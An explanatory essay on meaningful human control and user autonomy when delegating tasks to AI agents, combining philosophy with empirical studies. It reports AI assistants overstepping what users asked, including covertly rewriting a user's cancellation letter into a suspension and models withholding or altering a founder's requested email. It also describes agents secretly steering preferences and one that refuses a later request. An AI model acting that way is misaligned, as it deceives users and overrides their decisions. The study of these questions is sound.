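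The second property can fail dangerously when a driver thinks the car is in charge while the car's software treats the driver as in charge. In hiring, the employer and the applicants need to mean the same thing by words like "teamwork", and the program needs to apply that same meaning.

The third property requires that a person's responsibility not exceed her authority, and that her authority not exceed her ability. Suppose Ana is responsible for all 200 of the day's messages and may overrule the agent on any of them, but has only half an hour to read. At a minute per message, she can check 30. Her responsibility and authority both exceed her ability, and a veto over all 200 messages changes little when she can't read most of them. The designer should either find her a quicker way to check or make someone else responsible for part of the work.

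The fourth property requires more than tracing originally did. The person who chose the setting must have known at the time that it had moral consequences; it isn't enough that some engineer understood the risk of refusing invitations. An investigator must also be able to trace the refused invitation back to that choice.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues developed these properties through discussion across several disciplines, not by testing products. They say no simple yes-or-no check can establish whether a system has the first property. The list is still clearly better than the phrase alone because it lets a designer see what a system is missing. For example, an agent that keeps no log lacks the fourth property, even if its replies are good.

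### Whose reasons?

In a second story from Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, Lucy's neighbour John comes upon the same wreck while his car is driving itself. He knows he ought to stop but wants to go home. When he grabs the wheel and accelerates, the car disables the steering and pedals, pulls over, calls the emergency services and tells him to go and help. The car gives the public's reasons, as expressed in a legal duty to rescue, priority over John's.

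Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system can be under meaningful human control without always tracking its operator's reasons, as long as it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of others involved, such as designers or legislators. Ana's agent could therefore be under meaningful human control even if that control isn't Ana's.

People's reasons may conflict. Ana might want her agent to write so naturally that nobody notices it, while its developer wants an advertisement at the bottom of every message and her correspondents want to know when they are dealing with a machine. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, whose reasons are relevant depends on the case. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio add that reasonable people may disagree about the answer. This is fair, because a definition of control can hardly settle how much weight advertisers deserve. But it means Ana and the developer could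 agree on everything the agent does and still disagree about whether it is under meaningful human control.

Even if we agree whose reasons count, those reasons may not settle what the system should do. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that reasons don't always favour one best action, even after someone has weighed them all. Suppose Ana's old school and a conference in Lyon invite her for the same day, and neither is clearly the better choice. Even an agent that tracks her reasons perfectly can't use them to decide which invitation to accept. It could choose at random, but then her reasons wouldn't explain the choice, and it would be hard to justify to the school. In such cases the agent should probably ask Ana, since she may want to make the choice herself.

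### Good service and no say

Suppose the agent's settings freeze again, but this time it reads Ana's mail and calendar well enough to change its behaviour when her reasons change. When she falls out with a publisher, for example, it stops offering him meetings. This agent tracks her reasons. It also meets the tracing condition if an engineer at the provider understands it and accepts responsibility for it, even though Ana cannot intervene.

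This possibility comes from the theory's starting point. In Fischer and Ravizza's example, Sally has guidance control of the car even though her instructor would have stopped her from going any other way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven likewise use alternative scenarios to examine how a mechanism behaves, but they don't require that anyone be able to make those scenarios happen.

Defenders reply that an agent nobody can correct will sooner or later stop tracking, so in practice someone needs the power to correct it. They add that the third design property explicitly requires ability and authority. Both are good reasons for somebody to have that power, but that person could be the provider's engineer, whereas delegated control requires that Ana have it.

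She can also have delegated control of an agent that doesn't track her reasons. She had delegated control of the agent that offended her department, because she could have changed her September instructions at any time.

Wood argues that tracking isn't needed for meaningful control either. In his example, a man sets his office thermostat to 72°F (about 22°C). A colleague who falls ill in the cold is coming to a meeting, which gives the man a moral reason to turn up the heat, but he forgets. The thermostat can't track that reason, or any other. Wood says the man still has meaningful control over it and has simply failed in his duty to his colleague. Defenders of the tracking condition could reply that the system includes the man, and that this larger system failed to respond because he forgot. Wood could then say that they are describing good conduct rather than control.

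### What Ana wants and what she has reason to do

The dispute about the thermostat depends partly on what a reason is. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, points out that the theory treats two kinds of reason as one. A *motivating* reason is the belief and desire that someone acts on. A *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If Alida takes an umbrella because she wrongly believes it will rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. For the man in the cold office, his colleague's illness is a normative reason to turn up the heat, but it doesn't motivate him.

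The two kinds don't correspond to proximal and distal reasons, because a driver can be mistaken both about whether this is her exit and about whether an early night will help her career.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe reasons in terms of intentions and plans, which suggests they mean motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that the theory of meaningful human control needs normative reasons instead. An addict who takes a drug responds to his motivating reasons, because he acts on a desire for the drug and a belief that it will satisfy that desire. But he cannot respond to the good reasons he has for stopping, so he lacks control on Fischer and Ravizza's account, from which the theory of meaningful human control gets much of its plausibility.

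The argument is convincing as a reading of the theory, but it makes the theory less attractive to users. Suppose Ana wrongly thinks a journalist is a fraud and tells her agent to ignore him. An agent that tracks her motivating reasons ignores him, while one that tracks her normative reasons finds out that he is genuine and answers him. The second agent may serve her better, but it disobeys her. It would be safer for the agent to tell her what it has found and let her decide.

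One of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's own examples is also hard to fit to this reading. In it, a commander deliberately uses a weapon for an unlawful attack. They say the weapon meets the tracking condition because it responds to his reasons, bad as they are. If only normative reasons count, it is hard to see how the weapon meets that condition.

The theory should help identify who is responsible when a system does harm, and tracking is supposed to play an important part in that. Veluwenkamp points out that some moral theories, including many versions of consequentialism, hold that all normative reasons are *agent-neutral*, meaning that they are reasons for everybody. If a fact gives Ana, her provider and a stranger the same reason, showing that the agent responds to it doesn't single out any of them. Veluwenkamp concludes that the theory can't be combined with those moral views while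 tracking has this role. A defender could drop that role and rely on tracing to find the responsible person.

### A ban in disguise?

People who call for meaningful human control of weapons disagree about what it requires. Some scholars say that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda says that commanders can keep control by following proper targeting procedures beforehand, even if nobody is involved when the weapon fires. A weapon can therefore meet Roorda's standard without meeting the stricter one.

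Wood calls the stricter versions disguised bans on fully autonomous weapons. By definition, nobody guides or overrides such a weapon after launch, so requiring a person to control every individual attack would prohibit it. The rule would also prohibit some missile defences that militaries have used for decades, because they have to act faster than people can. Wood thinks people can instead control such weapons by setting limits in advance, though he assumes that those who deploy them are trying to obey the law.

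Wood's charge of disguise is only partly fair. Human Rights Watch, one of the groups he accuses, has said openly that only a ban can guarantee meaningful control, and Wood acknowledges that such groups call for a ban. The charge is stronger against anyone who presents the strict rule as a condition that an autonomous weapon could meet.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control doesn't require a person on the spot, but they doubt that existing procedures give commanders enough understanding of autonomous weapons. They also think that the robots of their time would not be under meaningful human control if they attacked without supervision in unpredictable surroundings. They leave open whether future robots could be.

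A rule requiring "meaningful human control" of mail agents would be ambiguous in the same way. If the phrase meant that Ana had to approve every message, the rule would in effect ban the agent she wanted. If it meant that an engineer somewhere had to understand the agent and take responsibility for it, the provider could comply without giving her even a stop button.

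## When does delegation respect the user's autonomy?

Suppose the provider does give Ana a stop button, settings that take effect, and a log she can read. She now has delegated control of her agent. The agent may still make decisions she wanted to make herself, or slowly change what she wants without her noticing. If either wrongs her, it does so by violating her personal autonomy.

### Ana's autonomy and the agent's discretion

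A head of department who lets her secretary decide how to organise a conference respects his autonomy in one ordinary sense. Ana could treat her agent the same way by not dictating its replies. But delegation can also respect, or fail to respect, the autonomy of the person who delegates, which matters more here.

A secretary may have a moral claim to some trust that a mail program probably lacks. Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, argues that personal autonomy and machine autonomy are only superficially alike, since people can answer to one another for their reasons and machines can't. Prunkl, in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the 'autonomy' of AI systems?*, argues that a system's "autonomy" is valuable at most as a means to performing its task.

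Prunkl also argues that one kind of autonomy can grow without reducing the other. In her example, Sarah is unusually busy, so she asks her friend John to do her grocery shopping and tells him to choose what he wants. John has plenty of discretion, but Sarah has hardly given up her autonomy, because nobody forced her to ask him or to eat what he bought. Prunkl thinks the same is true of AI, as long as the user delegates voluntarily and knows what she is agreeing to.

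The agent still needs discretion for Ana's sake, because she decided to stop dealing with 200 messages a day and an agent that consulted her about each one would undo that decision. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) describes a "delegation envelope", the set of actions a system may take unasked. The system must ask at the boundary, and must refer the matter to someone or do nothing outside the envelope. A system is often unsure whether an action falls inside, so it needs to be more confident that an action is authorised when the action is more serious. For example, the threshold might be 80 per cent for deleting a newsletter and 95 per cent for declining an invitation. If Ana's agent is 90 per cent sure that its instructions cover a message, it could then delete a newsletter but not decline an invitation.

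Strictly speaking, the agent can't respect or disrespect anyone. *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* (Laitinen and Sahlgren, 2021) argues that AI systems aren't moral agents and have no duties. Such systems ought to be certain ways, and the people who design and use them have a duty to make them so. If the agent's conduct wrongs Ana, those people have wronged her.

### What makes a choice her own

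Philosophers broadly agree that autonomy is self-government but disagree about what it requires. Gerald Dworkin and Harry Frankfurt hold that a person's motive is her own if she endorses it when she reflects. When a smoker who wishes he had no craving lights a cigarette, he acts on a motive he rejects.

In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) divide autonomy into competence and authenticity. Competence consists of abilities such as planning, memory and self-control. Authenticity requires that a person's values be her own, free of distortion or illegitimate influence from outside. They call endorsement accounts "static" because these depend only on the values a person holds when she decides. Since she might sincerely endorse a value that somebody planted in her, they also ask how she came to hold it. She must at least be able to notice that her values have shifted, or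 she can't judge whether the change fits who she is.

Relational accounts hold that autonomy depends partly on other people. In Laitinen and Sahlgren's version, respect from others and self-respect are parts of being autonomous. If everyone treats a woman as incapable of running her own life, she may come to believe it. *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Christman, 2025) mentions a related idea of "scaffolding", which includes the buildings and technology that enable people to live autonomously. A good mail agent could be part of Ana's scaffolding.

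Suppose that after a year with her agent, Ana no longer accepts evening events. She has thought about this change and is glad of it. On an endorsement account, the choice is hers. On a historical account, it may not be hers if the agent has been leaving the most interesting evening events out of its summaries. On a relational account, it also matters whether the agent's remarks that she "usually finds evenings too much" have led her to think of herself as frail.

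Theorists also disagree about whether Ana's autonomy depends on the content of her values. In *Autonomy, ethical*, Reath (1998) contrasts two kinds of theory. On the first, any values are compatible with autonomy if a person accepts them on her own. The second requires that she be able to revise her values in the light of objective or fully reasonable ones. The second kind is a risky guide for building agents, because a developer who disapproved of Ana's choices could treat them as evidence that she hadn't really made them.

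Governing oneself also differs from controlling one's life, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* points out. A patient confined to bed may control very little and still govern herself. Conversely, Ana could have excellent control of her inbox but fail to govern herself if she used that control to pursue wishes her agent had given her without her noticing.

### Conditions for handing over a task

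Sarah's arrangement with John suggests that Ana must understand what she hands over and hand it over voluntarily. She needs to know that the agent refuses invitations and roughly when it goes wrong, but not how a neural network works. Learning when the agent goes wrong is hard. Buijsman and colleagues note that radiologists learn to recognise when a scanner is producing bad images, while AI systems rarely give such signals. They suggest warning users when an input looks unlike the system's training data. Ana's agent might, for example, flag a letter from a twelve-year-old.

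It is less clear that Ana delegates voluntarily if conference organisers will deal only with agents, because she then has to use one. Prunkl argues that everyone depends on other people and on technologies such as electricity, so we should ask whether a particular dependence is legitimate. Ana's dependence is probably legitimate if she can choose among several decent agents and set her own terms. If her employer imposes one agent with fixed settings, she has delegated much less freely.

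Ana must also endorse the agent's goals. *Is Meaningful Human Control Over Personalised AI Assistants Possible?* (Kuilman, Nyholm and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that leaves flights out of a user's travel options because other people's preferences outweigh her wish to arrive quickly. Some users would welcome that policy, but the assistant would respect their autonomy only if they knew about it and agreed to it.

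Ana must also set the limits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy*, a person who claims authority over part of her life denies that anyone may exercise power there without her authorisation. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) judged separately how much work an AI should do and who should have authority over consequential decisions. So someone who wants the agent to write all her letters may still want to decide which jobs to apply for.

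Delegation respects the user's autonomy only if she can actually revise or withdraw the task. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies a distinction by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which tends to go to whoever has the information and takes the initiative. Penalties can also make a formal right useless. Buijsman and colleagues describe NarxCare, a program that predicts whether patients who ask for opioids may be addicted. Doctors may prescribe more than it advises, but those who do risk being labelled overprescribers, losing their licences and even being prosecuted.

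Historical accounts of autonomy also rule out covert steering, meaning influence on a person's choices or values that she doesn't know about and hasn't agreed to. An agent may recommend a talk and give its reasons, but it may not make the alternatives hard to find.

### Legitimate delegation

Mateescu proposes a similar list in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, arguing that reliability isn't enough once systems act on people's behalf, and that the relation between user and system must itself be legitimate. The last column applies the five conditions to Ana.

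| Condition | Question | How Ana's agent could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | Can she decide what to hand over, and change it later? | It refuses invitations because of a default setting |
| Bounded scope | Does its authority have clear limits? | It begins by booking talks and ends up negotiating fees |
| Intelligible oversight | Can she work out what it did and why? | Its log lists 200 actions and no reasons |
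| Contestability | Can she interrupt, revise or reverse its actions? | Refusals go out at once and she can't retract them |
| Preserved capacities | Does she still have occasions to supervise and judge? | She hasn't read an invitation herself for a year |

Mateescu is mainly concerned with "background delegation", in which a system keeps working while the user attends to other things. Calendar.help, an earlier scheduling assistant, arranged meetings by email and handled much of the negotiation. Mateescu thinks it posed little threat to users' agency because its task was narrow and users saw and corrected what it did. Microsoft's Copilot Actions can book restaurants and buy tickets in the background. Users authorise each task, but Mateescu leaves open how years of relying on it would affect their judgement.

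The fifth condition is a useful addition, because a user who can no longer tell when the agent is wrong gets little from a right to correct it. But the list doesn't explicitly ban covert steering. Ana could authorise her agent, limit it, read its log and reverse its actions while it changed what she wanted. *EEFA* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, has a similar gap. It measures "autonomy preservation" by whether an agent stays within its scope, asks for confirmation, allows intervention and refers matters to the user when it should. Those are good tests of delegated control, but an agent could pass them all and still steer Ana's preferences.

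### Autonomy in one domain

How much Ana should keep for herself depends on the kind of task. Buijsman and colleagues study *domain-specific autonomy*, the capacity for self-governed action in a particular area of skill or expertise. A person can lose it in one area and keep it in the rest. A programmer who can no longer write code alone may have lost nothing important if she produces better code with an assistant. Buijsman and colleagues consider it far more serious to lose autonomy in making decisions or control over one's values.

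Laitinen and Sahlgren make a related point with an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor. Having to stop at red lights restricts movement but hardly violates anyone's autonomy, while hindering someone's religion is serious. Ana can safely forget how to find a free slot in five people's calendars, but not how to choose which invitations deserve her time, because that choice expresses her values.

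The two kinds of task may look alike. Buijsman and colleagues discuss a hiring manager who uses software to cut 250 applicants to five or six. She may think of this as clerical work, but if the software is biased, she unknowingly acts against her own commitment to fairness.

They recommend giving people tasks of their own instead of having them correct a machine's work. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI system examined the images independently, and either could send a patient for further tests. This arrangement found more cancers with less work than the standard two radiologists. Similarly, Ana could choose among the month's invitations before she sees the agent's ranking, and leave the bookings to the agent.

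### The invitation she would have accepted

To judge whether Ana's agent wronged her by refusing her old school's request, we first need to know what she wanted. Kuilman and colleagues distinguish what a person's behaviour reveals, what she says she wants, and what she would choose if rational and informed. Ana has turned down nine of her last ten unpaid talks, so an agent that copied her behaviour would decline. She told the agent to refuse minor requests, but that doesn't settle whether this one is minor. If she had known that her favourite teacher was retiring that day, she would have accepted at once.

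An agent that worked from informed preferences might have got this right, but Kuilman and colleagues point out that its choices would be harder to understand. Ana would struggle to tell its insights from its mistakes, and might accept a bad decision because she assumed the agent knew better.

The mistake alone doesn't show disrespect. If Ana knowingly let the agent judge which talks were minor and accepted that it would sometimes misjudge, she has a grievance like Sarah's when John buys the wrong cheese. But if she never meant to let it refuse invitations and the provider had turned that feature on by default, the agent made a decision she hadn't delegated to it. That would be true even if she had wanted to decline. The students in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) seem to have seen it this way. When they regretted delegating to a general-purpose agent, the reason was unauthorised action rather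 than incorrect output.

Ana had an off switch the whole time, but she first learned of the invitation from the log, after the school had found another speaker.

### Overruled for her own good

Suppose Ana now tells her agent to accept a keynote in Lyon. The agent has learned from her mail that she is sleeping badly and has missed two deadlines, so instead of accepting, it tells the organisers that she is very interested and will confirm in the spring. This is *paternalism*, interference with a person's choice for her own good without her consent.

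In *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026), 360 participants managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a startup and worked with a scripted AI assistant on a letter supporting the company. After another investor withdrew, they chose to pull out and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. For 60 of them, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without telling them about the change. They could send the letter, ask for changes or hold it back.

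The 60 participants who got the altered letter could veto every word of it, but 45 sent the suspension letter, seven sent a proper cancellation and eight sent nothing. When the assistant obeyed, 53 of 60 sent the cancellation they had asked for. Participants who got the altered letter were no more likely to feel that the assistant had questioned their decision than those whose assistant obeyed.

Afterwards, 34 of the 45 said they wanted to suspend the investment, while 11 still wanted to cancel it. The altered letter may have persuaded some of the 34, but Yang asked them only after they had sent it, and 26 of the 60 people with an obedient assistant also ended up preferring suspension. The experiment was also a simulation with little at stake, but real models can behave this way. When Yang had six of them help a founder who decided to keep his company private, nine of 90 runs produced the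 email to the board that he asked for. In 36 runs, the model wrote an email that turned his decision into a pause or a delay, and in the other 45 it withheld the email.

The agent may be right about Ana's health, and she may thank it in June. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which argues that AI should support human flourishing, asks when a system may resist a person's stated preferences for her longer-term good, and who is entitled to define that good. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes treating assistants as fiduciaries, advisers with a duty to put their clients' interests first. In one example, a user asks for the best vape. A strict fiduciary might refuse to help, but the paper concludes that an assistant should advise the user and not act as a moral authority.

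*SIGMA* (2026) includes a principle that fits Ana's case better, under which the model should make risks clear and then respect the person's choice, because that person has to live with the consequences. The agent can remind Ana of the two deadlines instead of secretly writing to Lyon. If she knows everything it knows and still wants to go, they disagree only about how she should live, which is for her to decide. On a relational account, the secret delay also insults her, even if it turns out well, because it treats her as someone who can't run her own life.

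Speaking up also has a drawback. In another of Yang's groups, the assistant asked participants whether they wanted to hear its view before it drafted the letter. Only 61 per cent went on to send one, compared with 88 per cent when the assistant simply obeyed. An agent that raises every worry will hold up many decisions its user had already made, so it should raise worries mainly when a lot is at stake.

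### When the agent changes what she wants

In the third case, the agent obeys every instruction. Each morning it summarises Ana's invitations, describing corporate events first, in lively prose, and school visits last, in a single flat line. It learned this order from other customers. After a year, Ana finds school visits dull and tells the agent to refuse them.

There is some evidence that AI systems can influence people in this way. Buijsman and colleagues report an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and others in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model biased for or against it. Both their posts and their opinions afterwards leaned in the direction of the model's bias. Only 10 per cent noticed the bias when it matched what they already thought, compared with 30 per cent when it didn't. In another study, people who had classified medical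 images with a biased AI system kept making more errors after the researchers removed it.

Buijsman and colleagues infer from these short experiments that small shifts could accumulate over years. If they do, the damage would be hard to repair. A person can often regain a skill by practising without the machine, but someone whose values have changed has to judge the change by her new values.

Accounts of autonomy differ most sharply on this case. Ana endorses her dislike of school visits when she reflects on it, so nothing is wrong under the endorsement account. Under the historical account something is wrong, because she didn't know what had changed her mind. Whether she was manipulated is a separate question. The provider may have been merely careless, and some theories of manipulation count carelessness while others require an intention to influence.

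One might object that friends, teachers and newspapers also shape what people want, often without anyone noticing. Ana may love opera because a flatmate played it constantly. Buijsman and colleagues' test requires only that she be able in principle to become aware of the shift. That is too weak to distinguish the flatmate's influence from the agent's, since almost any influence would come to light if someone showed her enough evidence. A better test is whether she has a realistic chance of noticing. She knew about the flatmate's music and could have complained, but she never saw how the agent had rewritten her mail.

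Buijsman and colleagues recommend "positive friction", small interruptions that make people reflect. Once a month, the agent could show Ana ten refused invitations in their original wording and in random order, and ask whether she still agrees. How well such interruptions work needs more research. An off switch is even less useful here than in the other two cases, because Ana likes her agent and doesn't want to turn it off.

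### Giving away important choices

People often hand over decisions that matter to them, and seem to do so autonomously, even though delegation that respects autonomy is supposed to leave those decisions in their hands. A nun lets her superiors decide where she will live, and a patient tells her surgeon to do whatever he thinks best. Reath (1998), in *Normative dimensions of autonomy*, notes that the main accounts of autonomy allow people to bind themselves after critical reflection. If Ana hates choosing between talks and asks the agent to do it for the next five years, making her choose would be paternalistic too.

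The objection succeeds against any rule that people must make every important choice themselves, because a decision can still be Ana's own if she knowingly gives it to someone else. Yang describes a programmer who told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code, because the programmer wanted to learn the architecture. When the programmer later asked for complete code, the assistant enforced that rule and refused, and the programmer was delighted. Still, the later request came from the programmer too, and the assistant could easily have misjudged which instruction to follow. Such rules would be safer if they included a way to cancel them. Ana might ask for one that she can lift only after waiting a day.

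Returning a choice to someone who has delegated it can also be disrespectful. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) has categories for AI replies that stress that the decision is the user's and for replies that ask what matters most to her. Such replies may help Ana if she is wondering whether to leave her job, but if she has asked the agent to pick a restaurant, it ignores her request by replying this way.

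Some choices plausibly can't be delegated without undermining the user's autonomy. The clearest example is whether to keep delegating. If Ana gave up that choice permanently, she could no longer revise anything else, and her future self would have to live under rules made by someone with different values. She also can't delegate the choice of what to value in general, because she would then have no view of her own from which to endorse what the agent does.

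Other choices are valuable partly because a particular person makes them. Ana can let the agent improve the wording of an apology, but if it also decides that she is sorry, she hasn't apologised. Likewise, she hasn't forgiven a friend if the agent made that decision for her. This is less clearly true of moral decisions as a whole. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research suggesting that people are especially reluctant to delegate them, but donors reasonably let charities decide whom to help.

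Medical choices near the end of life are harder to classify. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) examines an AI agent that acts as a patient's proxy in advance care planning, in which people decide what treatment they want in case they later can't say. A patient may have chosen the agent carefully and agreed with everything it said, but once she can no longer speak, she can't correct it. People already accept this risk with human proxies, so it doesn't rule out using an agent, but someone she trusts should have the power to correct the agent in her place.

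## What does a user lose by giving up direct control?

When Ana hands her mail to an agent, she gives up direct control of it by definition, but she may lose other things too. She may be less safe if the agent makes worse mistakes than she would. She may miss deciding for herself, or stop feeling that her letters are her own doing. She may also forget how to write a tactful refusal. Any of these losses can happen without the others. For example, a woman who takes a robotaxi to the airport may be safer than if she drove but still miss driving, while her husband, who hates driving, loses only his skill at parking.

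### Safety and skill

Direct control is sometimes less safe, for example when a passenger orders a self-driving car to stop in the middle of a highway. Giving it up is most dangerous when the machine fails and somebody has to take over. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* gives two examples, the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Such accidents suggest that operators may be unable to work out what is wrong, find a solution and regain control, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop performance problem.

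A person can get worse at handling emergencies and still be safer overall if automation prevents enough of them. Suppose a driver meets ten emergencies a year and mishandles one. With automation she meets only two, but she is out of practice and mishandles one in four, or one every two years. If automation had only cut her emergencies to six, she would mishandle an average of 1.5 a year and be less safe than before, because her loss of skill would outweigh the drop in emergencies.

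There is less evidence about the skills office workers lose. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* cites research in which knowledge workers with more confidence in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. Less effort isn't yet a loss of skill, since people with calculators also put less effort into arithmetic. Ana would learn whether she had lost any skill only when she had to write a difficult letter without help.

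### What people will pay to decide for themselves

Someone may insist on making a decision because she expects to make it better than anyone else would. To test whether she also values deciding for its own sake, an experimenter has to separate the right to decide from the benefits it brings her.

An experimenter can measure what the right to choose is worth to someone by treating each arrangement as a gamble. Suppose Ana is indifferent between choosing a present herself and leaving the choice to her assistant. Each option has some chance of a good result and some chance of a bad one. The experimenter later offers her the same two sets of chances as plain lotteries, with nothing to decide, and asks what guaranteed sum she would accept instead of each. If she asks for 10 euros for the lottery that matches her own choice and 11 for the one that matches her assistant's, the right to choose must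 have been worth about one euro to her, because it made up the difference.

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) developed a method for measuring whether and how much people value decision rights beyond any practical benefit. A large majority of their subjects did. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) tested whether desires for independence from others, power or self-reliance could explain this, using experiments in France and Japan. Subjects in both countries valued control for its own sake, and self-reliance was the only motive that made a significant difference.

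In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) used a simpler design. Participants chose whether to bet on themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly, and estimated each person's chance of success. Suppose a correct answer pays 20 euros, and Ana gives herself a 50 per cent chance and her partner 55. She can expect an average of 10 euros from betting on herself and 11 from betting on her partner. If she bets on herself, she gives up 1 of the 11 euros she could have expected, or about 9 per cent.

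Participants bet on themselves in 64.9 per cent of the decisions, whereas people who cared only about money would have done so in 56.4 per cent, judging by the participants' own estimates. On average, participants were willing to give up between 8 and 15 per cent of their expected earnings from the bets.

Overconfidence can't explain that gap, because the comparison already uses what participants believed about themselves. But it can explain part of what looks like a love of control in ordinary life. An earlier draft of *The Control Premium* compared participants with people who wanted only money and had accurate beliefs. Participants were 20 per cent more likely to bet on themselves than those people were. Overconfidence accounted for some of the difference, but 34 per cent of it could be explained only by a wish for control. Ana may likewise think she answers her own mail because she enjoys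 it, when she does so mostly because she thinks she is better at it.

The quiz and its stakes had little in common with running an inbox. A participant who bet on her partner also couldn't instruct him, check his answer or change her mind, whereas Ana can do all three with her agent when its settings work. The premium therefore measures what people will pay to avoid depending on someone they can't influence, and they might pay less to avoid delegated control. People may also bet on themselves because it's more fun, apart from any desire for control.

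### How to measure a feeling

In psychology, the *sense of agency* is the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. According to *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control*, it plays a key part in how people assign moral and legal responsibility, and may also motivate them to act.

The obvious way to measure people's sense of agency is to ask them how much control they felt, but they may report what they think they ought to feel. A less direct method is to ask them to estimate the time between an action and its effect. When people act voluntarily and something happens as a result, the two events seem closer together than they were, an effect psychologists call *intentional binding*. For example, if a tone sounds 600 milliseconds after someone presses a key, she might estimate the gap at 450 milliseconds when she feels that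 she caused the tone and at 550 when she doesn't. (These figures are invented.) Researchers therefore treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used this method in a simulated cockpit. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes the procedure. When an alarm warned of a conflict with another aircraft, the participant chose a new heading, entered it and pressed a button to carry it out. Feedback then showed whether she had avoided the conflict, and she estimated the time between pressing the button and getting the feedback. The experimenters tested four levels of automation. The more of the sequence they automated, the longer the estimates became, so binding grew weaker. The estimates were also related to what participants said about their own agency.

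The agreement between the two measures is reassuring because participants probably didn't know what their guesses about time would reveal. But the guessing method works only when an effect follows an action almost at once, so it can't be used for an email that Ana's agent answers at three in the morning under an instruction she gave in January. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) also note that recent work questions whether designers can learn much from such techniques about how users will fare. They used ratings instead.

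### Four household robots

Yang, Patel and their colleagues at the University of Washington wanted to know whether using a robot weakens the sense of agency because the machine acts by itself or because somebody else is involved. They showed 21 people a 90-second video of a household robot, described four versions of it, and asked six questions about each, such as how much control they would have and how responsible they would feel. Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 5. The last column of the table gives the average ratings estimated by a statistical model fitted to these answers.

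| Version of the robot | Who determines what it does | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| The user drives it by remote control | The user, move by move | 3.4 |
| The user teaches it, then it acts alone | The user, in advance | 2.5 |
| It acts alone as the manufacturer programmed it | The manufacturer | 1.5 |
| A hired professional drives it by remote control | The professional | 1.4 |

In this model, the rating drops by 0.87 points when the robot acts alone and by 2.00 when a third party is involved. The two effects don't add up, because once a third party is involved, it makes almost no difference whether the robot acts alone. Trust also affects the rating, and a user who trusts the hired professional would rate that version at about 2.6.

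This suggests that Ana would mind her agent's independence less if she had taught it herself than if the provider had decided how it behaves. But participants were also told that the user could take over the robot she taught with a controller if she disliked its behaviour, while the manufacturer's robot could start jobs that nobody had ordered. So participants may have valued the power to step in rather than the teaching. The rating of 2.5 is also below the middle of the scale, although Yang and colleagues say that teaching the robot "highly preserved" the sense of agency.

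Participants also ranked the robots for particular jobs. For watering plants and fetching the mail, most preferred a robot that acted alone. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medicine after surgery, they overwhelmingly wanted to drive the robot themselves. For jobs like feeding the dog or playing board games with a sick mother, some preferred a hired professional to a robot they had taught, because they wanted a human involved. One compared it to hiring a pet sitter. Others ranked the remote-controlled robot lower because they doubted they could drive it well, which is a sensible reason to give up direct control.

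All 21 participants were recruited through an American university and were between 18 and 34. Eighteen were women. None used a robot in the study, so their answers are good evidence of how they expected to feel, but people may feel differently after using one in the kitchen for a month.

### Three weeks with a guide robot

In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?*, Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2026) observed six blind people who each visited a museum in three separate weeks, holding the handle of a suitcase-shaped robot that led them. When people or objects blocked the way, users could speak to those nearby, move the obstacle themselves, or press one button to make the robot ask people to move or another to make it ask for help. A third button gave a spoken description of the surroundings.

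At first the participants tried the functions out of curiosity. Later they used the functions for particular purposes, and they increasingly let the robot speak for them in noisy or crowded places while still speaking for themselves in quiet ones. Earlier research had found that users preferred to take over when a robot got stuck. Hata and colleagues conclude that people may see the robot as the more effective speaker in some conditions. Some visitors stepped aside at once, but others misunderstood the request.

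Six participants and three visits are too few to show how common this pattern is. The design also can't separate growing trust from practice with the buttons or fading novelty. Its advantage over a questionnaire is that participants chose what to delegate while facing a real crowd. How much control a person loses also depends on what they could do before. Someone who can't see whether two people or two suitcases are in her way gives up little control by letting a robot find out, and she can still decide to move the suitcases herself.

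### The email that went out

The 20 students in *Assistant or Actor?* who regretted letting OpenClaw act for them were all computer science undergraduates. They had asked it to find a payment deadline, write to a professor, compare internships, plan a schedule and check an assignment before submission. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

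The email task was the exception, with trust at 3.10 and the wish for approval at 4.65. For the other tasks, trust was at least 3.80 and the wish for approval was at most 2.85. All 20 participants mentioned that the email had gone out without a confirmation step. Checking which version of an assignment to submit had the highest stakes but didn't cause the same reaction, probably because the student could still look at the file before handing it in.

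The researchers don't conclude that people mind losing control only when they can't undo the result, because an email is also visible to someone else and reflects on its sender, and the study didn't vary these features separately. The students also rated the email as the least successful task, at 3.70, while the others scored 4.30 or more, so poor wording may have added to their unease.

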